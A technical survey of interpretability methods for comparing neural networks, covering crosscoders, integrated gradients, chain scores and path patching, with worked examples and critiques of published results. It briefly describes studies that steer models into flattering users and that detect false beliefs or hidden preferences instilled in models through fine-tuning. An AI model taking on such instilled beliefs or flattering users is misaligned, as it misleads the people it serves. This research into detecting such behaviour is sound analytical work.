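The example comparing the language and main idea networks shows that much work remains after a match is found. Joint group 56 has a correlation of 0.75 with a feature group of statistics such as the number of sentences and the variation in their length. Its correlation with the main idea score is only −0.13, so it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that score. Joint group 92 also has a correlation of −0.13 with the language score, and weak correlations (−0.20 and 0.22) with a group of word lists and a group of rhetorical relations. Both groups' correlations with the scores fall short of the 0.2 threshold, although the groups may have passed it on another measure that the paper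 doesn't list for them.

Joint group 46 correlates more strongly with the difference between the two networks (−0.39). However, the feature group it matches consists of the networks' own errors and the difference between them, so the match only shows again that the group is related to disagreement, not which property of an essay is responsible.

Many joint groups also correlated with school demographics. The correlations alone could not show whether the networks were scoring students by background or the groups were tracking essay topic. Fiacco and colleagues looked at the essays and found that some prompts came only from certain schools, so many of these groups probably track the topic.

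### What a shared group has in common

The overlap between the scorers is probably too large to be due to chance. ICA software normally gives all its components equal variance. If a weighted sum of A's components and a weighted sum of B's components have correlation r, PCA can replace them with their sum, whose variance is proportional to 1 + r, and their difference, whose variance is proportional to 1 − r. When r is close to 1, the difference has almost no variance, so the 95% rule discards it and leaves one shared direction.

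For organization and main idea, the second reduction cut 174 components to 125. The 49 discarded directions held at most 5% of the variance, which is 8.7 units out of 174, or about 0.18 each. So 49 pairs of matched sums had an average correlation of at least 0.82. In two unrelated networks with the same number of components and essays, the best matches would average less than 0.6. The 0.82 figure assumes that the components had equal variances in the second reduction. If so, the organization network's activations contained nearly everything that the main idea network's did, which would explain the zero in the table.

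The networks could overlap this much without scoring essays in the same way. All four appear to start from the same pretrained Longformer, so a shared group may predate their training on scores. Running the original Longformer through the same analysis would help identify such groups, but the paper doesn't report this. The networks also processed the same essays. Fiacco and colleagues balanced the training data to weaken the link between length and score, but the predicted scores still correlated with word count at 0.44 to 0.55. Two networks that both track length would share a group even if they otherwise worked differently. And because all the activations come from one token position, a shared group, like the 2019 entailment groups, can't be used to trace the route to the output.

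The alignments with known features are less certain than the overlap itself, especially in the smaller comparisons. With 72 essays, two unrelated quantities have a correlation beyond ±0.2 about 9% of the time. The language and support comparison had 38 feature groups, so an unrelated joint group would match at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.91³⁸, or about 97%. With 407 essays and 114 feature groups, that probability falls to about 0.5%.

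The importance test is lenient too, since a group can pass it on any of five measures: the scores of either network, the errors of either network, or the difference between the networks. Depending on how closely these measures are related, 3 to 14 of the 38 joint groups for language and support would pass both tests by chance, and the study found 13. Fiacco and colleagues call this comparison an outlier and attribute it to the small number of essays. A threshold that rises as the sample shrinks would have been better than a fixed 0.2.

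### Crosscoders

A crosscoder also analyses two networks together, but it learns far more features than a layer has neurons and uses only a few of them for each input. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic, in what they describe as a preliminary research note. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a dictionary of features. A crosscoder uses one dictionary to rebuild the activations of two models:

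```
activations of A ≈ bA + f1*dA1 + f2*dA2 + ...
activations of B ≈ bB + f1*dB1 + f2*dB2 + ...
```

The number f1 measures how active feature 1 is on the current input, and most features have a value of zero. The lists dA1 and dB1, called directions, describe how feature 1 appears in each model's neurons. Each direction is similar to a list of loadings, so a crosscoder feature is most like a co-firing group within one layer.

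Each feature has a single activity shared by both models and a separate direction for each model. If feature 1's direction in B, dB1, has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of B. Researchers at first took this to mean that only A had the feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They compared the base model, trained to predict text, with a chat model made by training it further on conversations. For each feature, they computed the relative difference between the lengths of its two directions:

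```
Δ = 0.5 * (1 + (chat length - base length) / larger of the two)
```

Δ is 1 if the base direction has length zero, and 0.5 if the base and chat directions are equally long. A feature counts as "chat-only" if its Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. In the original type of crosscoder, 3,176 of the dictionary's 73,728 features were chat-only.

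### Features that only seemed to be new

Most of the 3,176 were artefacts of the training penalty. The original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to its training objective to keep few features active. Each feature's penalty is its activity times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive.

In complete shrinkage, a crosscoder learns a length of zero for a feature in a model that has the feature. Suppose a feature always has activity 1, and its true strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the crosscoder minimises half the squared error plus 0.3 times the length, the best length is the true strength minus 0.3, or zero if that is negative. It therefore learns a length of 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, which raises Δ from 0.85 to 1.

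In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two. If the feature's directions in the chat and base models have lengths a and b, one shared entry with activity f adds f(a + b) to the penalty. Separate chat-only and base-only entries add fa + fb, which is the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared entry. Splitting also saves space in the dictionary if the feature sometimes fires in only one model. A fully accurate description would then need three entries (shared, chat-only and base-only), but two achieve the same loss. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with almost the same direction. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly on different inputs, so some splits reflect a difference in when the models use a feature, even though both represent it in the same way.

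To detect false exclusives, they multiply a feature's activity by its chat direction and find the scaling factor that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first factor by the second. If the feature fires on ten inputs, and the concept is present with equal strength on all ten in the chat model but on only eight in the base model, the ratio is 0.8. A feature that only the chat model has should get a ratio near 0. They count an exclusive feature as false if its ratio is above 0.6. Fitting the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error separately helps distinguish the two artefacts, because decoupling leaves the feature in the reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error.

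To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed average number of features active per input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't push short directions to zero. It also discourages splitting, because a split feature counts as two active features instead of one. The table gives the number of false features among those each crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the model with more training.

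| Model with further training | False, L1 penalty | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 | 1 of 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 | 13 of 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 | 2 of 17 |
| Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, medicine | 235 of 246 | 0 of 0 |
| Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 | 0 of 0 |

BatchTopK did better even when Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers of features, so its advantage did not come only from labelling fewer features as exclusive. Of the 3,176 Gemma features with the highest Δ from each crosscoder, 301 had a ratio below 0.2 with BatchTopK, compared with 13 with the L1 penalty. The zeros in the last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK, because it labelled no features as exclusive there and so could not have labelled any wrongly.

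They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the chat directions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predictions for the next token (a word or part of one) with the chat model's own, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Over nine tokens near the start of a response, adding the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the higher Δ reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 penalty, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other half.

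Even a good crosscoder misses much of the difference between the models. Adding all of its features closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens and 59% over whole responses. Adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses than adding the features did. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that is new in the chat model from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

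### Exclusive features that a crosscoder misses

BatchTopK can also make the opposite mistake. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. They tried giving each model its own budget of active features, but the additional exclusive features were more affected by decoupling. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features also tend to fire on many inputs and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

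All the comparisons so far involve a model and one derived from it, or scorers that probably derive from the same model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models trained by different companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features. An exclusive feature has no direction in the other model, so training to reduce the error in reconstructing that model's activations can't push the feature towards being shared.

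Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, particularly when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false exclusives, some of which were shared concepts while others matched no concept. The researchers accept these errors because they want to screen new models for unknown behaviour, and further tests can weed out false alarms. The same errors would exaggerate the difference between two networks if the aim were to measure how much they share.

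The dedicated crosscoder's design sets an exclusive feature's direction in the other model to zero, so in real models that zero is not evidence that the feature is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They then steered both models by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Most of the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features got the highest exclusivity score. Many more of the ordinary crosscoder's supposedly exclusive features got the lowest score, meaning that they also worked in the other model.

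They also tested the shared features with steering. They took a direction that causes Llama to flatter the user, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' Qwen directions. Adding the combined direction to Qwen produced similar flattery. This is stronger evidence of a common feature than the correlations between the essay scorers, because it shows that the shared features can be used to predict what an intervention in the second network will do.

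One exclusive feature in Qwen controlled alignment with the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Steering with each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. But Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features labelled as exclusive do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Across five training runs with different random seeds or partition sizes, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American one four times, and some narrower features about China only two or three times. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Jiralerspong and Bricken also apply "exclusive" only to the representation, so Llama may have learned about the party's narratives without having a matching direction for them.

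Their method struggled in preliminary comparisons of a model with its own descendant, where the differences can be very small. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case. An ordinary crosscoder gains little from representing a rare, weak change, because the change contributes almost nothing to the total reconstruction error. Delta-Crosscoder adds a second error term for the difference between the two models' activations on the same text, and allows only the non-shared features to reduce it. It is also trained on responses written by both models, since the effects of the further training are easier to find in those responses.

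The researchers tried this on ten models with deliberately narrow changes, such as false beliefs or a preference instilled through number sequences. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared features that had the most extreme relative lengths. They report finding features that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models, and that earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. One of the strongest features in the model trained on number sequences fired on both cats and numbers. However, the researchers knew what each model had learned, which makes a relevant feature much easier to recognise than when comparing two unfamiliar networks.

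## Measuring what a single chain of neurons contributes

Chain scores take the difference between a network's output on an input and its output on a reference input, and divide it among all the chains of neurons that lead from input to output. They extend integrated gradients, which divides the same difference among the input features alone. Co-firing groups and crosscoder features can show that two networks represent the same thing, but unlike chain scores, they don't trace a route from input to output.

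### Integrated gradients

The gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so by that measure x contributes nothing to the output.

Integrated gradients average the gradient over a straight line instead. The line starts at a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, and ends at the actual input x. Its points are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. The score of input i is its distance from the baseline times the average gradient:

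```
IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) * ∫ (∂F/∂x_i) dα        α from 0 to 1
```

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Researchers approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

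Two networks that compute the same function always have the same integrated gradients, because the gradients depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that scores without this property may carry information about the architecture. That is a drawback when explaining a prediction, but comparing the internal pathways of two networks requires this information.

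The straight line is also a choice. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, which change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole line. Changing one input at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". They and others have proved that certain sets of axioms single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

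### From inputs to chains

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons using the chain rule. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum with one term for each neuron in a hidden layer. Each term is the neuron's response to the input times the output's response to the neuron. A neuron's conductance is its term integrated along the line and added up over all inputs. The conductances in any single layer add up to the output change. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that treating the hidden layer as the input and integrating along the route its activations take gives the same number.

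Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an ImageNet classifier with 100 images. When they removed filters starting with the highest conductance, the predicted label changed after 3.7 filters on average. An earlier measure left out how much the neuron's own activation changes along the line. Removing the top ten filters by that measure changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images.

Applying the chain rule at every layer splits the output change into single chains. If A₀ is an input, A₁ to A_{L−1} are one neuron from each hidden layer, and A_L is the output, the chain's contribution is

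```
C = ∫ (∂A_L/∂A_{L-1}) * ... * (∂A_2/∂A_1) * (∂A_1/∂A_0) * (x_0 - x'_0) dα
```

Here x₀ and x′₀ are the values of the chain's input in x and in the baseline. Each derivative covers only the direct effect of one neuron on the next. The derivatives must be multiplied at each point on the line before integrating, because multiplying their averages would generally give a different result.

The contributions of all chains add up to F(x) − F(x′). Summing the contributions of only the chains that start at one input gives that input's integrated gradient, and summing those of the chains that pass through one neuron gives that neuron's conductance. A subnetwork's contribution is the sum for the chains whose neurons and connections all lie inside it.

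### An idle neuron that isn't idle

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, illustrate these scores with a small network that has two inputs, a and b:

```
c = a * b
d = a + b - c
```

LSTM gates and transformer attention multiply activations together, which an ordinary neuron doesn't do. At a = 1 and b = 2, c is 2 and the output d is 1. With a baseline of zero, a = α and b = 2α along the line from the baseline to this input.

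The chain a → d has a derivative of 1 everywhere, so it contributes 1. On the chain a → c → d, the derivative of c with respect to a is b, or 2α, and the derivative of d with respect to c is −1. The product is −2α, which integrates to −1. The two contributions cancel, so a has a total contribution of zero and appears to have no effect on d.

Path patching measures a chain's contribution by intervening on the chain. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used this technique to find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. It patched one component and froze the other attention heads so the change couldn't travel through them. It then recorded the effect on a chosen receiving component and ran the model again with only that component changed. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the technique into a general framework.

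Patching a → c → d in the small network means computing c as if a were 0 while leaving a at 1 for the direct connection to d. Then c is 0 and d is 3. The chain's effect is the original output minus the patched output, 1 − 3 = −2, which is twice its contribution. The table compares each chain's contribution with the effect of patching only that chain and the effect of keeping that chain while patching all the others.

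| Chain | Contribution | Patch only this chain | Keep only this chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The two chains through c depend on each other because c is a product. Patching a → c → d removes the whole product if b → c → d is intact, but has no effect if b → c → d is already patched, because the product is then already zero. The contribution of −1 is the average of these two effects, and only the contributions add up to the actual output. Liu and colleagues show that in this network the contributions equal Shapley values, which average a chain's effect over every combination of the other chains being patched or intact. In other networks, the two can differ.

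A contribution of zero also doesn't mean that a has no effect. Setting a to 0 while b stays at 2 raises the output from 1 to 2. The contribution is zero because increasing a raises the output at the start of the line, where b is small, and lowers it at the end, and these effects cancel. With the baseline (0, 2) instead of (0, 0), only a changes along the line. The chain a → c → d then contributes −2, as in path patching, and the total for a is −1. Neither baseline is wrong, but (0, 0) measures the effect of changing both inputs, while (0, 2) measures the effect of changing a when b is already 2.

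### The same function with different chains

A second network can compute the same function in another way:

```
u = 1 - a
v = 1 - b
d = 1 - u * v
```

Multiplying out gives a + b − ab, as before. Input a now has only one chain, a → u → d. The derivatives along it are −1 and −(1 − 2α), and their product, 1 − 2α, integrates to 0. The one chain from b contributes 1. The input scores are therefore 0 for a and 1 for b in both networks, as implementation invariance requires, but the chain scores are 1, −1, −1 and 2 in the first network and 0 and 1 in the second.

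Input a has opposing effects in the second network too. The derivative along its chain falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so the effects cancel along the line instead of between chains, and this kind of cancellation can't be seen in a chain score.

So chain scores can detect a difference in how two networks lay out a computation, which input scores can't. Unfortunately, they also change under some trivial rearrangements, though not all. In the earlier XOR network, y = h1 − 2·h2 with h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the chain x1 → h2 → y contributes −1 on the input (1,1) with a zero baseline. Swapping the two hidden neurons changes only the chain's label. Multiplying h2's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the contribution at −1, because the factors cancel in the product. A neuron with no outgoing weight gets a contribution of zero. In these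 respects chain scores are better than comparisons of activations.

But one can also replace h2 with two copies whose outgoing weights add up to −2. If both weights are −1, each copy's chain contributes −0.5. If the weights are −7 and 5, the chains contribute −3.5 and 2.5. The network computes the same function in every case, so the function doesn't determine the size of the strongest chain or how much the chains cancel. Two networks can differ greatly in both without using meaningfully different algorithms.

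### Grammatical number in an LSTM

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) introduces the chain formula under the name "influence paths". It contrasts the formula with the 2019 method of Fiacco and colleagues, which relies on neurons firing together instead of on influence.

They studied how a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia chooses between "run" and "runs" after a phrase such as "the boys behind the tree". The output was the score of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. For the baseline, they replaced the subject's embedding with the midpoint between its singular and plural embeddings. Only the grammatical number of "boys" therefore changed along the line from the baseline to the original embedding, so the contributions measured the effect of number alone. With a blank baseline, they would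 also have included the effects of the word's other properties.

An LSTM keeps a cell state, a list of numbers that it updates at each word, and uses gates to control what enters and leaves it. Lu and colleagues first treated each gate or state as a single component. The same chain of components was the strongest in every type of sentence they tested. It enters the first layer's cell state at the subject, moves up to the second layer's cell state, and stays there until it leaves at the verb.

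When the verb directly followed the subject, there were 16 chains, and the main chain made 47% of the positive contribution for singular subjects and 33% for plural ones. With a prepositional phrase in between, there were 6,946 chains, and its share was 10% for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. These shares are still hundreds of times the average, but other chains made most of the positive contribution. For plural subjects with a prepositional phrase, the main chain contributed more than a randomly chosen chain only 91 or 92% of the time, so it can't have been the strongest in every sentence.

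Lu and colleagues then split the part of the chain in the second layer's cell state into its 650 neurons. Neurons 125 and 337 consistently contributed most. An earlier study had identified the same two neurons in the same model using a quite different method, ablation. But that study assigned one neuron to singular subjects and the other to plural ones, while Lu and colleagues found that both neurons mattered for both kinds of subject. They suggest that the ablations were misleading because they set activations to zero, which may not be a neutral value for grammatical number.

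The number of an intervening noun, such as "tree", reached the verb by the same kind of chain, usually with a smaller contribution. This contribution helped when the two nouns had the same number and hurt when they didn't. Lu and colleagues conclude that the network still tracks the subject when it makes errors, but the intervening noun's contribution outweighs the subject's.

The researchers tested the chains by fixing selected gates at their average values. The full network chose the right verb in 87% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase. Accuracy fell to 70% when they kept only the subject's main chain, and to 51%, about the same as guessing, when they removed only that chain. Removing the intervening noun's chain raised accuracy to 93%. So the network depends on the subject's main chain, but that chain alone recovers only about half of the network's advantage over guessing.

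### Sets of chains in BERT

Transformers have too many chains to score one by one. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a small BERT has at least a million chains per sentence if each node is one word position in one layer. The estimate rises to at least 10¹¹ if the nodes also include attention heads, which move information between positions, and skip connections, which copy a position's representation past the heads.

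They therefore scored sets of chains, called patterns. A pattern lists some nodes in order and includes every chain that passes through all of them. The search starts with all chains from one word to the output. It adds the position in the first layer that gives the pattern the largest total contribution to the output, then does the same in each later layer. A second round chooses one head or skip connection for each step, which leaves a single chain.

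This search can miss strong chains when they pass through a node whose total is close to zero, like neuron a in the small network. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best pattern. On average, the patterns it found had more influence than at least 999.96 of 1,000 random ones, but with at least a million chains to choose from, that doesn't show they were the strongest.

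Of the attention heads and skip connections in the resulting chains, 75.4% were skip connections, so much of the information stayed at its own word position through most layers. This is a problem for methods that trace information by attention weights alone. Oddly, in one sentence with a singular subject, the word "that" influenced the verb through the same attention head as the subject, as if it were a singular pronoun. In a similar sentence with a plural subject, "that" influenced the verb through a different head, although its grammatical role was the same.

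Lu and colleagues tested the patterns by setting all other nodes to zero. Patterns of word positions kept accuracy between 96% and 100% on seven tasks. The same number of random positions gave 52% to 60%, and positions chosen by conductance gave 71% to 95%. On one task, choosing between "himself" and "herself", the reduced network was right 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the original.

The reduced network probably did better because Lu and colleagues kept only the patterns of words that pushed BERT towards the correct answer, which removed the words that misled it. The accuracies therefore overstate how well the patterns reproduce what BERT does. Single chains did worse, scoring 56% to 70% on four subject-verb tasks where the original network scored at least 96%.

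They also measured how much the patterns varied between sentences built from the same template. Across six grammar tasks, BERT did better where the patterns were more consistent. Comparing chains like this is straightforward because all the sentences go through one network, so head 5 in the last layer, for example, is always the same component.

### Finding the strongest chains

Liu and colleagues say their measure of a chain's contribution is mathematically equivalent to the one used in influence paths. They add the rule for subnetworks, a proof that the contributions are complete at every level, and a search that finds the k strongest chains without scoring every chain.

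The search builds chains from the input forwards. For each unfinished chain, it calculates an upper limit on what any chain that begins with it could contribute. To get this limit, it multiplies the derivatives so far by the largest product that any continuation could have, ignoring signs, at each point on the line, and then adds up the results. It always extends the unfinished chain with the highest limit. When a finished chain's exact contribution is at least as high as every remaining limit, no chain still to be found can be stronger.

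In the first small network, chains from b can contribute at most 2, and chains from a at most 1.25. The search extends b first and finds that b → d contributes exactly 2. It can return b → d as the strongest chain without evaluating any chain from a.

Liu and colleagues tested the search on networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The largest had 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 1.5 × 10²⁸ chains. A laptop with 36 GB of memory found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes, though memory use peaked at 80 GB. The search is not guaranteed to stay fast, since loose limits would make it extend many useless chains. Memory is a more immediate problem for language models. The derivatives between two layers of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, would take 2.5 TB to store in full.

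An exact search finds strong chains that picking important neurons layer by layer can miss. In a three-layer network, a search that kept only the top neurons at each layer had to list about 10,000 times as many chains as requested before it found all the strongest ones. A search that kept the top connections instead had to list about 100 times as many.

Liu and colleagues also argue that computation is sparser at the level of chains, because less than 0.1% of the chains accounted for half of the output, compared with almost 10% of the neurons in a layer. However, this network has about 1.6 billion chains and only 128 neurons per hidden layer, so half of the output could involve as many as 1.6 million chains but only about 13 neurons in a layer. A person trying to understand the network would therefore have much less to examine with neurons.

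### Cancellation in trained networks

Liu and colleagues used chains to study a "silent" neuron in the first hidden layer of a three-layer MNIST network. Neuron 13 was often active on images of a 3, yet it barely contributed to the network's score for "3". The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 routes through the next two layers, and their positive and negative contributions to that score were large and almost equal in size. The small net effect therefore came from strong chains cancelling out, rather than from all the chains being weak. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for the digits 8 and 9, where the neuron's net effect was large.

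They chose this neuron because it was active, important for other images and silent on these, which makes it deliberately atypical. So they also measured cancellation for all 128 neurons in the layer, across every combination of image class and output. For each neuron, they divided the total size of its contributions, ignoring signs, by the size of their sum. This ratio was roughly three times as high for chains as for the neuron's connections to the next layer. Some increase is inevitable, because splitting a sum into smaller parts can never reduce the total size of the parts, so only the size of the increase is a finding about these networks.

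The contributions also predicted the effects of interventions fairly well. Liu and colleagues patched each of the neuron's 100 strongest chains in 3,001 settings, each with a different set of other first-layer neurons reset to the baseline. A chain's contribution was close to its patching effect, with a difference much smaller than many of the differences between settings. Patching all the positive chains at once, or all the negative ones, changed the output by about the sum of their contributions. The cancelling chains therefore have real effects in this network, although the −7 and 5 example shows that another network could compute the same function with much less cancellation.

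Switching between black, gray, white and average-image baselines barely changed the positive and negative totals, though the net contribution changed somewhat. The strongest chains were mostly the same, usually with more than 80% overlap. On a few images, nearly all the contributions changed sign between two baselines. The neuron's activation on the image lay between its values at those baselines, so it rose along the line from one baseline to the image and fell along the line from the other.

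The second case is a network that predicts how mouse retinal cells fire in response to natural movies. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, where a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. Counting channels instead of neurons leaves 16 × 16 = 256 chains for each retinal cell. For one cell at one moment, three of these chains together reproduced the model's receptive field (the pattern of light and dark that would most increase firing at that moment) with a correlation of 0.95.

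The 0.95 measures agreement between part of the model and the whole model. The whole model's predicted firing rate for that cell had a correlation of 0.57 with the rate recorded from the retina. The 253 chains left out were not necessarily inactive. Across all 36 recorded cells, the total size of the chain contributions was typically 6.2 times the net output, and every cell showed some cancellation.

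### Matching chains between networks

Chains are harder to match between separately trained networks than single neurons are, because every neuron in a chain needs a counterpart, and some neurons have none. If 80% of the neurons in each layer had a match, and matches in different layers were independent, about half of the chains through three hidden layers would have a complete match. With 12 hidden layers, only about 7% would. Even when a chain has a complete match, the corresponding connections could differ in strength between the two networks.

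Liu and colleagues compare networks without matching their chains. They trained three MNIST networks from different random starts and found nearly the same distribution of cancellation ratios in each. This shows that cancellation wasn't specific to one network, but two networks could have the same distribution and still use entirely different chains.

Liu and colleagues also trained a second retina model from a different random start and compared how the chain contributions changed over time. Each model gives a table with one row per moment and one column per chain. They compared the tables using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of moments look similar in both tables, so the order of the columns doesn't matter. The two tables scored 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match in this sense, and shifting one table in time reduced the score to 0.03. They conclude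 that the method recovers the same circuits and dynamics from independently trained models.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the contributions in each table add up to the model's predicted firing rate, minus a constant. Both models predict the same cell, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.93. For two tables with a single column each, CKA is the square of the correlation, so the predictions alone would score 0.93² = 0.86. Much of the 0.91 could therefore come from chains in both models contributing more when the cell fires, even if the two models use different chains. The time shift also destroys this common timing, so it can't rule out this explanation. A better test would compare the tables after removing whatever the predicted firing rate explains.

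Other results do suggest some similarity. In both models, the leading group of chains that rise and fall together reproduced the receptive field with a similarity of 0.96, and the cancellation ratios were 3.0 and 3.1. But the receptive field and the firing rate also describe what a model computes, and two models that fit the same cell well should agree on both even if they work differently inside.

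Chains are easier to compare when their parts have the same meaning in both networks. For a network and its fine-tuned copy, one can subtract the contributions chain by chain, using the same inputs and baseline. Two LSTMs of the same design have the same gates and states, so one could check, without matching neurons, whether grammatical number takes the same route through both. Lu and colleagues studied only one trained LSTM, so it remains unknown whether their main chain would reappear after retraining.

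## Removing a pathway or keeping nothing else

In a removal test, a researcher switches off the pathway and sees whether the output changes, which checks whether the network needs the pathway. In a keep-only test, the researcher switches off everything else and sees whether the output stays the same, which checks whether the pathway is enough without the rest. A pathway can pass either test and fail the other.

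Suppose neurons p and q both have an activation of 1 on some input, and two networks combine them differently:

```
network 1:  y = 1 - ReLU(1 - p - q)
network 2:  y = ReLU(p + q - 1)
```

Both networks output 1. In network 1, the output stays at 1 when we set p to zero, and also when we keep p and set q to zero. So p is sufficient for that output but not necessary. In network 2, either change lowers the output to 0, so p is necessary but not sufficient.

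Removing a pathway is the same operation as keeping only the rest of the network, so a pathway is necessary exactly when the rest is not enough on its own. The two tests, removing a pathway and keeping only that pathway, disturb the network to different degrees. Removing a dozen neurons may leave most activations near their normal values, whereas keeping only a dozen puts the network in a state that probably no real input produces. A pathway may fail the keep-only test for that reason alone.

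### One neuron per layer in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between patches, and a feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for chains of influential neurons in the feed-forward networks.

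Wang and colleagues first compared two models trained on ImageNet, both with 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. ViT-B-16 learned from labelled images. MAE-B-16, a masked autoencoder, learned to fill in hidden patches of images before learning to classify them. For each image, they scored every neuron separately, using integrated gradients as that neuron alone rose from zero to its actual activation, and picked the five with the highest scores. The distribution of these neurons across the layers was "almost inverted" between the two models.

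Counting neurons by layer requires no matching of individual neurons, so it is a fair way to compare two networks of the same design. But this comparison involves only one trained model of each kind, so it can't show that the training method caused the difference. Single-neuron scores also miss redundancy. In network 1 above, p and q both get a score of zero because the output stays at 1 while either one rises from zero. A layer with few high scores could therefore contain many redundant neurons.

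Wang and colleagues reason that visual information has to pass through every layer, so each layer should have at least one important neuron. They therefore search for a chain with one neuron per layer. These chains are unsuitable for following up on the difference between the two models, because they are evenly spread over the layers by definition.

To score a set of neurons together, they raise all the activations from zero to their actual values at once, with α running from 0 to 1. If w1 to wN are the actual activations and F is the predicted probability of the correct class, the joint attribution score is

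```
JAS = (w1 + ... + wN) * ∫ (∂F/∂w1 + ... + ∂F/∂wN) dα
```

The search is greedy. It picks the highest-scoring neuron in the first layer, then the second-layer neuron that gives the highest joint score with that neuron, and so on to the last layer.

### A problem with the joint score

Ordinary integrated gradients multiply each activation by its own average gradient, but Wang and colleagues' printed formula multiplies every activation by the sum of all the gradients. If the output is F = w1, with w1 = 1 and w2 = 5, the gradients add up to 1 and the activations to 6, so the score is 6. But the output changes by only 1, because F doesn't depend on w2.

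This can make the greedy search choose a neuron that has no effect on the output. Suppose the search has already chosen neuron a, and the next layer contains neurons b and c. The output is a + b, so c has no effect on it. The activations are 1 for a, 1 for b and 5 for c. Adding b gives a score of (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4, while adding c gives (1 + 5) × (1 + 0) = 6, so the search chooses c.

The published scores fit this reading of the formula. A probability can't change by more than 1, but the average score for one model, ViT-L-32, was 1.0086. The joint score therefore lacks completeness and doesn't measure a contribution in the way the chain scores described earlier do.

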